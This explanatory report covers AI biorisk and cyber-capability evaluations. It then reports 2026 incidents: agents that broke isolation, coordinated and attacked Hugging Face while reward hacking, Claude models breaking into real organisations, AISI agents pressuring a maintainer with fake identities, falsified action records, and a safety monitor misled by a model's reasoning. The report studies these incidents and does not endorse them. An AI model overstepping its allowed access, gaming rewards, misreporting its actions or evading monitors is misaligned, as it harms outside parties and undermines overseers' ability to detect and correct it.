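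The figures 4.16 and 1.4 come from different tasks and measures of success, so comparing them doesn't show that most of the benefit is lost in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against such comparisons. But together with the models' high test scores, these studies suggest that answering questions about an experiment is much easier for AI than helping a beginner carry it out.

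Expert-level tests also give mixed results. *ABC-Bench* (2026) measures how well AI agents do work that needs both biology and software skills. Leading models match or exceed human experts on it, though the comparison included few experts. In a related experiment, a 2025 model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to join pieces of DNA. This could matter a good deal, since a novice using a robot wouldn't need the manual skill to do such work by hand.

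Automated laboratories still need people, though. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model helped design more than 36,000 experiments for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Humans chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on choosing the next experiment in 20 real research projects. The best two met about 41% of the grading criteria. The researchers' company wants to improve such agents, but this doesn't seem a reason to doubt that the agents did poorly.

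None of these tests replaces a new laboratory trial with novices. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which ten novices wrote a plan using the company's new model and ten others used a rival's. The median score was zero in both groups. Nobody carried out the plans, and without an internet-only group the exercise can't show how much either model helped. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Nobody seems to have published a trial like Hong and colleagues' with 2026 models yet.

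### How developers rate their own models

AI developers add safeguards without waiting for such trials. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The higher rating, "Critical", is for a model that could help experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without people. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI began treating a model as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

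That decision came during Hong and colleagues' trial, whose participants were using OpenAI models of about the same generation. The trial result doesn't show that the rating was wrong, because a company that can't rule out a danger may reasonably act as if it exists, especially when the possible harm is so large. But the result does mean that readers shouldn't take a High rating as a measurement of uplift.

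Anthropic has two thresholds for AI models that could help people with chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known types of these weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help more capable attackers, such as a moderately funded team with experts, to use new weapons to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes like COVID-19. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that it had a model that met CB-1 but none that met CB-2.

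CB-2 matters more for a global catastrophe, which would have to be dozens of times as deadly as COVID-19. It is also harder to test, because nobody can safely check whether a model helps by trying to make a new pandemic pathogen. Both companies rate their own products, and no outside confirmation of either rating seems to be public. Part of the evidence is probably too dangerous to publish. The companies have a commercial reason to set ratings low, though a high rating can also help them advertise a model's power.

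### Forecasts with and without AI

Forecasters have tried to put probabilities on all this. The three estimates below use different events and conditions, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | Event | Lower AI capability | Higher AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, survey of 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, per year | 0.3% | 1.5% |
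| Forecasting Research Institute, survey around the trial | Human-caused outbreak in 2028 with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeed | 0.7% if 25% succeed, 1.3% if 50% do |
| Model of lone attackers | Epidemic from an attack by one person, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |

The first row comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The higher figure, 1.5%, assumed several then-hypothetical AI capabilities, including a score on the Virology Capabilities Test equal to that of a top team of virologists. Models have now reached that level, going by the scores Hindustan Times reports. But 1.5% isn't the current estimate, because that score was only one of the conditions. The experts also gave their figures before the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, where the same kind of test score predicted little.

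The second survey did include that evidence. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest with 16%.

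After hearing the result, forecasters cut their median estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. That seems a sensible reaction to one small trial. The forecasters also expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial. That may be too low if better advice fixes the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues describe.

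*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the third estimate. Its higher figure, 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a fairly complex pathogen and helps them plan an attack. Dividing that figure by the increase in the probability of an epidemic gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Such models depend heavily on their assumptions, and a web abstract of the same report gives lower probabilities, 0.1% rising to 0.6%, and about 10,000 deaths.

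An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is also 8,000 times smaller than a global catastrophe with 800 million. The surveys in the table don't cover the likelihood of the larger event, but an older forecasting tournament did cover such extremes. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both the experts and the superforecasters among the tournament's 169 participants considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. They made those forecasts in 2022, before most of the AI progress relevant here.

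### Screening, detection and vaccines

Someone with a digital plan for a pathogen still has to make it physically, and many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies. These suppliers can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity, and many large ones do so voluntarily. But ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that one careless supplier can undermine the others' screening. China has about 34% of the world's providers, so rules in the United States alone would leave a gap.

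The US strengthened its DNA screening rules in November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy DNA only from suppliers that use independently verified screening. Suppliers must also verify customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers machines that print DNA in a laboratory, which would otherwise let buyers bypass suppliers. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

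The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI, which campaigns to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend it to every supplier. It is odd to aim the rule at the scientists who are easiest to supervise, though suppliers that also sell to privately funded buyers may decide to screen everybody. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could also spread abroad if foreign companies have to follow them to sell in the US.

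Design tools make screening harder because a screener that only looks for close matches to known pathogens may not recognise a new design. The screener also has to judge what a sequence could do. Screening will probably work better against novices copying a known pathogen than against experts making a new one, and experts are also the most able to carry out the later steps.

If prevention fails, health services can still stop an outbreak by finding it early and reducing how many people each patient infects. Testing, isolation and vaccines all help, but they have to come quickly. In the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists had a genetic sequence in January 2020 and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines that December, which was extremely fast by past standards but still too late for many people. An engineered pathogen might spread faster or be harder to make a vaccine against.

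AI can also help defend against engineered pathogens. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Silicon meets DNA* puts the lab's funding at £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some writers also propose mass surveillance to catch attackers before they act, but this has serious dangers of its own.

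### Accidental release

An engineered pathogen could also escape from a laboratory by accident. A leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. Homeland Security News Wire, summarising an article in the medical journal BMJ, notes that laboratory leaks are not uncommon. Parry and colleagues' survey counted both accidental and deliberate outbreaks, so its 0.2% estimate covers more than terrorism.

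AI could make lab accidents more likely by allowing more people to do more experiments. It could also help researchers make a pathogen more dangerous to study it, as two groups did with bird flu in 2011. Safeguards against malicious users would do little to prevent these accidents, because the researchers and their purpose are legitimate.

Governments can limit the riskiest experiments. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a US policy from July 2026 that bans federal funding for research that is likely to make biological agents more harmful in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. The policy applies to any agent that might meet the criteria, not just those on a fixed list. This helps if AI starts to suggest changes that no list anticipated, but a laboratory has to recognise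 the danger before it starts the experiment.

Homeland Security News Wire warns that an AI agent doing automated research with a broad scientific goal, access to laboratory services and weak supervision could take a dangerous step that nobody asked for. There is no public case of this in biology. For now, the more immediate concern is probably that an ordinary laboratory will use AI to run experiments faster than its safety committee can review them.

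## AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure

Cyberattacks on infrastructure mostly harm people indirectly, by stopping services they need, such as electricity, clean water, hospital care or payments. The number of deaths therefore depends more on how long the service is down and what people can use instead than on how sophisticated the attack was.

### From a software flaw to a power cut

Most large programs contain flaws that their makers don't know about. An attacker who finds one can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a computer do something its owner didn't intend. The exploit may give access to a single machine, often an office computer. The attacker then moves through the network towards the machines that run the service. In a waterworks or power station, these include industrial controllers, small computers that open valves and run pumps. Tampering with them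 can stop the service, and people come to harm if it stays down longer than their backups last.

An attack can fail at any of these stages. In 2020, malicious software spread from a US gas company's office network into its control network and locked the screens that operators watch. It did not affect the controllers, and the company kept control of its operations, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article based on government documents. Many attackers don't need to find a new flaw. Hammer writes that every confirmed incident at a US water plant, pipeline or power facility began with a basic lapse, such as a shared password.

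AI is better suited to attacking infrastructure than to making biological weapons, because everything up to the disruption happens on computers. Attackers don't need to do the kind of laboratory work that most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at. The closest equivalent barrier is knowledge of industrial equipment. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that attackers once might have had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals, and that AI now reduces the time and expertise they need.

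### The 32-step test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

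AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which focuses on industrial systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version never finished the second simulation, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

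In the simulations, the model starts with access to a network that has no security staff or defensive tools, and it isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, a model that otherwise finishes 60% of its attempts would finish about 12%. That would still be a serious threat if someone attacked a hundred companies at once. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but can't say whether it could defeat good defences.

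The tests may also understate what the models can do, because AISI limited how much text a model could process in each attempt and results were still improving at that limit. From a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The newest models have exceeded that trend, though only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

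### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI has a "Critical" rating for cyber capability as well as for biology. A model meets the cyber rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, gave this rating to GPT-6 Astra, the first model to receive it. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer behind it, and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but at first limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

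An outside test gives a more mixed picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. These results may be consistent with OpenAI's, since the two companies may define "hardened" differently and experts led OpenAI's assessment. But the public case for the Critical rating still rests mainly on OpenAI's own tests.

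Irregular also tested evasion, where Astra scored 52% and the older model 51%. If that result holds outside the test, the models have improved much faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. AISI's simulations can't measure evasion because nobody in them is looking for an intruder.

### AI in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords the model listed as obtained didn't work. Anthropic published little that outsiders could use to check this estimate of AI's share of the work.

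Spying is easier than sabotage in one respect, since a spy doesn't need to get past the office network. But the same access may be useful for sabotage later. Hammer cites a 2024 warning from US agencies that Chinese state hackers had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis.

Attackers are also using AI against industrial equipment. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes an official US warning from August about a campaign against industrial controllers. Around that time, attacks changed the water pressure in some American towns, and officials advised people to boil their water. Sabin also cites a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers forced a British power plant to shut for four days, without affecting the country's wider supply. In January, attackers used Claude against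 a Mexican water utility but failed to reach its operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

In the study in that headline, by the cybersecurity company Frenos, three leading models produced workable attack plans about 90% of the time. But the researchers supplied the information the models used, and some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. The Mexican attack shows how much can go wrong between planning an attack and causing a shutdown.

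Attack counts don't yet show an obvious jump from AI. The security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times analysis. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 40% higher than the 2025 total, slightly above the average growth of around 36% a year since 2020. None of the attacks the company's researchers analysed was fully automated. AI could still be making individual attacks more harmful, which case counts wouldn't show.

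### Losses in billions

The costliest cyberattacks so far were probably WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-copying worms that spread in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry had an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers tried to limit the damage to Ukraine, but the worm did severe harm worldwide. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of the two worms could have cost about $100 billion.

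*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites an estimate that ordinary cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. NotPetya's damage was about 2% of the central figure.

Both worms used leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle for would-be attackers is getting an exploit that works on very common software and lets a worm spread without any action by a user. They asked security experts and forecasters to assume that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write such an exploit within three months. Under that assumption, the respondents' median probability of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and it took place before Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach this level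 in 2031, which Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

Power cuts could cost even more. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge described a hypothetical attack that would leave 93 million Americans without electricity. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* puts the economic losses at up to $1 trillion.

GovAI's more recent *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that even $100 billion in damage would require a blackout of about a week for 100 million people. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for up to six hours. In person-hours without power, GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times larger. Its figures imply a cost of roughly $140 per person per day. At that rate, the blackout in the Lloyd's scenario would have to last 75 days to cost $1 trillion. Lloyd's presumably assumed higher daily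 costs or counted losses that continued after the power returned.

### What mass death would require

Few deaths have been traced to cyberattacks. In 2025, King's College Hospital in London said that a cyberattack on its laboratory services had contributed to the death of a patient who had waited a long time for a blood test result. Cyberattacks have probably contributed to other deaths without anyone noticing, because death certificates seldom mention a delayed ambulance or a cancelled operation. But nothing on record suggests that these uncounted deaths come anywhere near the toll of a pandemic.

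To kill on a catastrophic scale, an attack would have to keep services down for a long time. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can cope with a two-day blackout but not a two-week one. Engineers usually respond to failures by restarting equipment, restoring data or running pumps by hand, so the attacker would have to break machinery that is slow to replace, or keep causing new failures faster than engineers can repair them. GovAI examined both approaches and found no single technical obstacle. The limit seems to be the ability to coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, and AI agents may eventually make that coordination much easier.

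To cause a global catastrophe, the outage would also have to cover many regions at once. Even if all 93 million people in the Lloyd's scenario died, which is far beyond anything Lloyd's suggested, the toll would be about 1.1% of humanity, and the 10% definition requires almost nine times as many deaths. Countries run different grids with different equipment, and those that still had power could send food, fuel and engineers to those that didn't. A flaw in software that all these countries use could remove some of this protection.

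Backups would also have to fail for an attack to be catastrophic. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes a fictional attack in 2030 that hits power, banks, phones and transport together while hospitals run short of backup power. This is more dangerous than a blackout alone because the backups depend on the other services. Generators need fuel, and suppliers need working pumps, roads and payments to deliver it.

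For these reasons, a cyberattack is unlikely to kill hundreds of millions of people by itself, though it could set off a bank run or a war. Few attackers could attempt an attack near that scale. GovAI thinks the strongest states may already be able to cause $100 billion in damage to the US grid, but fear of retaliation seems to hold them back outside active conflict. That fear would do less to deter a small group that was hard to identify.

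### Faster attacks and uneven repairs

Researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Attackers need only one way in, and AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and a working exploit. Infrastructure is an especially easy target because operators can't simply switch off a water system to update it. Hammer counts about 50,000 community water systems in the United States, most of them small and without an IT department.

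Defenders have advantages too. A software company can use AI to look for flaws in its own code before release, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. In August 2026, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a language behind about 70% of websites. Some had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. But Adevărul reports that US officials linked hurried updates to several recent outages, including one that affected air traffic.

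If enough people install a security patch, it can stop a worm before it reaches many of the computers without the patch. Suppose each infected computer would infect ten others. If more than 90% of computers have the patch, each infection leads to fewer than one more on average, and the worm dies out. This doesn't protect against a targeted attack, which doesn't need to spread. If 95% of American water systems patched a flaw, an attacker could still choose among the 2,500 that hadn't.

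Expert panels told FAS (2026), an American science policy organisation, that financial incentives and liability rules often favour letting risk build up over making repairs. Sabin notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security at water utilities, then withdrew the rule after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

Changing the infrastructure itself may help. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US research laboratory, argues that with solar panels and batteries spread across the country, an attacker would have to disrupt many more targets. This helps only if the targets operate independently, because a million batteries controlled by one supplier's software could fail together.

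For now, attackers probably have the advantage against old industrial equipment, while defenders have a better chance with software that updates itself. Developers can help defenders by giving them new models first, but a head start of a few months does little for a utility that needs years to replace its controllers. Most of Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought a four-month head start would reduce the risk from worms, though several doubted that it was long enough. Defenders may not get much longer. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

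## Accidents with AI systems, from software failure to loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company's computers although nobody had told them to attack it. When an AI system causes harm that nobody intended, that harm is an accident, even if the system uses the same skills as a deliberate attacker.

AI accidents can happen in at least three ways: a system can fail at its task, many systems can fail together because they share a component, or a capable system can pursue its task in ways that nobody authorised. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly distinguishes AI that fails at something people want from AI that succeeds at something they don't want. Better models will probably make fewer plain mistakes, but they may also find more methods that their operators would have forbidden.

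### When a system fails at its task

AI systems often fail in situations that their designers or training data didn't cover. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

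An error by one self-driving car can harm only the people nearby. For a similar error to kill thousands, the system would have to control something much larger, such as a power grid, or give advice that people follow without checking. False nuclear alarms and runaway trading programs are the usual examples. Human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people tend to stop paying attention when they watch a machine that is nearly always right.

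### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if their parts are well made and their operators are competent. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and little time to intervene. Perrow thought that nuclear plants had both properties, unlike dams, whose parts interact simply, and universities, where there is usually time to correct a department's mistake. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, although they may be rare.

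His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close. A light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, another instrument seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

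A stuck valve or a misleading light would have been a minor fault by itself. The operators failed because the faults combined in a way that nobody had trained them for, and their reactions, which were sensible given what they believed was happening, made things worse. Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve this, since every device adds interactions. He also thought it hard to organise a plant that is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires a drilled, central response.

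Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have both properties and still have very few accidents, thanks to constant training and staff who report small errors. The theory is also weakened by the lack of a good way to measure complexity beforehand, so it can be easier to use for explaining accidents than for predicting them. It is still useful for AI, because an AI agent can add interactions that nobody planned and can act faster than a person can follow. "Dimensional Characterization" recommends studying how the whole system is controlled in such cases, because checking one part at a time will miss the interactions.

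### The CrowdStrike outage

A failure can also spread widely without complex interactions if enough people depend on the same part. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of input where only 20 existed, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. But the disruption was far out of proportion to that share, because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

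CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't run long enough to receive the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. The company's chief executive said that more than 97% of the Windows machines with its software were back online by 25 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million.

The fault was in ordinary software, but the same thing could happen with a widely used AI model. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system fails on 1% of days. On an average day, ten hospitals have a failure, and more than 25 almost never do. If all the hospitals instead use one system that fails everywhere at once on 1% of days, all 1,000 have a failure on the same three or four days a year. The average is still ten per day, so a regulator who looked only at average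 reliability would see no difference between the two cases.

A failure in a shared AI model might also be harder to notice than a crashed computer. For example, a model could recommend slightly wrong drug doses for weeks before anyone noticed. However, a company that runs a model on its own servers can restore the previous version for all its customers at once, which CrowdStrike could not do. Sending updates to a few customers first would catch many faults with little effort, though probably not those that appear only in rare situations.

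### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case of unauthorised action by AI agents began in early July 2026 as a test, in which OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents difficult hacking problems to solve on isolated computers. To measure their full ability, OpenAI omitted some of the safeguards it uses for customers. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

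Many of the agents had problems with no legitimate solution, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. This is called reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing it as intended. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected a scoring program to check how they had reached each answer, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about that program. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its scoring program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents still gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

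The case partly fits Perrow's theory. Unsolvable problems, training that rewarded teamwork, large budgets for each agent and shared infrastructure would probably not have caused the attack individually. But the coupling was fairly loose. An agent left the first unauthorised message for others on 12 May, during training, and a team at OpenAI noticed similar activity later that month. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise its significance. They repaired the affected service, which erased the messages, but the agents were communicating again within days. OpenAI had weeks to intervene, so it is hard to call the accident inevitable.

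The attack shows that a large group of agents can divide work, persist for days and harm an outsider without any person directing them. Agents often described the attack in their reasoning as unauthorised or unethical. Some then refused to take part, but of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined.

The attack is much weaker evidence about lasting loss of control. Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack a day later. The agents did not resist a determined attempt to stop them, but OpenAI can't take credit for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other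 circumstances.

### Claude on the open internet

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

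In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped after concluding that it was real.

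Anthropic at first argued that these cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. It revised this view in a second assessment, which found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had taken harmful actions to complete a narrow task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Replays of the research model's run suggested that its decision to stop may have been lucky.

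This second assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. It also found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to avoid oversight. These findings are reassuring, but Anthropic was examining its own models, and METR had not yet reported the results of its independent investigation.

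AISI deliberately gave its test agents internet access to see what they could do with the tools available to a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alarm and found no resulting real-world harm.

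These figures can't give a general rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it first searched, whereas nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, included an unsanctioned action. AISI's runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some tasks also had faulty instructions that made them seem impossible, although agents misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. If the lower rate held elsewhere, 100,000 similar runs would still produce about four break-ins.

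### The pauses in training

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI also kept a significant number of other workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

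Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside security tests of its unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, with new monitors that block an action if a model seems to be trying to leave its test environment.

An experiment gave Anthropic a further reason to look at training. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where cheating was possible, and in simulations this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations, which suggests that flawed training tasks can teach a model to take harmful shortcuts elsewhere. The experiment doesn't prove that such tasks caused the July incidents, and Anthropic doesn't think they were the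 only cause.

The pauses show that AI companies can stop some of their most valuable work when they see a serious problem. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if a problem took a year to fix and a competitor carried on. Both companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when it was safe to restart.

### From an incident to a catastrophe

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot readily stop or correct them. In the sudden version, a capable system escapes correction within perhaps hours or weeks and then causes great harm. The argument that the 2026 incidents point towards this outcome depends on four further steps: more capable systems, wider access to the outside world, the ability to persist after operators try to end them, and failed correction. Sienicki and Sienicki note that such a system need not be hostile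 to people, since access and continued operation can help with almost any goal.

Greater capability is the easiest step to support. The Hugging Face attack already required skills that few people have, and models are still improving quickly at cyber tasks. But an agent that can break into servers can't necessarily make a pathogen or keep a power grid down for weeks. The agents also showed poor judgment. They spent days attacking a company when they had nothing to gain, and sometimes disrupted each other's work. Greater capability also doesn't have to bring worse behaviour. In a simulation of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which is still high. Anthropic doubts how well this result carries over to the real world.

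Access depends much more on human decisions. The agents reached websites and cloud servers, but none of these reports describes one reaching a weapon, a water system or a laboratory. Companies may grant such access because it makes agents more useful, but they can also refuse it or require a person to approve dangerous actions. The incidents show that a developer can be wrong about what its agents can reach, which is a good reason to assume that agents have more access than intended.

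There is far less evidence for persistence. To survive a shutdown, a system would need a copy of its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), powerful computers that its operators don't control, and a way to keep paying for those computers. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out. Agents at OpenAI and AISI left notes or accounts that other agents later used, so some of their work outlasted them. This is a much weaker kind of persistence, because it ends when the operators no longer start new agents.

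The evidence for failed correction is stronger if correction includes noticing the problem. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first unauthorised message and the alarm that led to a full investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. But once people knew, they could stop the agents fairly easily. A catastrophe would have to happen before anyone noticed, or the agents would have to defeat an active attempt to stop them. No public incident shows agents defeating such an attempt.

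AI systems show early signs of behaviour that could make them harder to correct. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests aimed at the scoring program. When Anthropic ran one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

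Sienicki and Sienicki describe the underlying problem as a gap, G = C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is what AI systems can do and C_control is people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. The two have no common unit, so the formula can't show how close a catastrophe is. Even knowing that the gap is widening wouldn't show whether people still have enough control, and a gap that isn't changing may already be dangerous.

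### Test failures or failed containment

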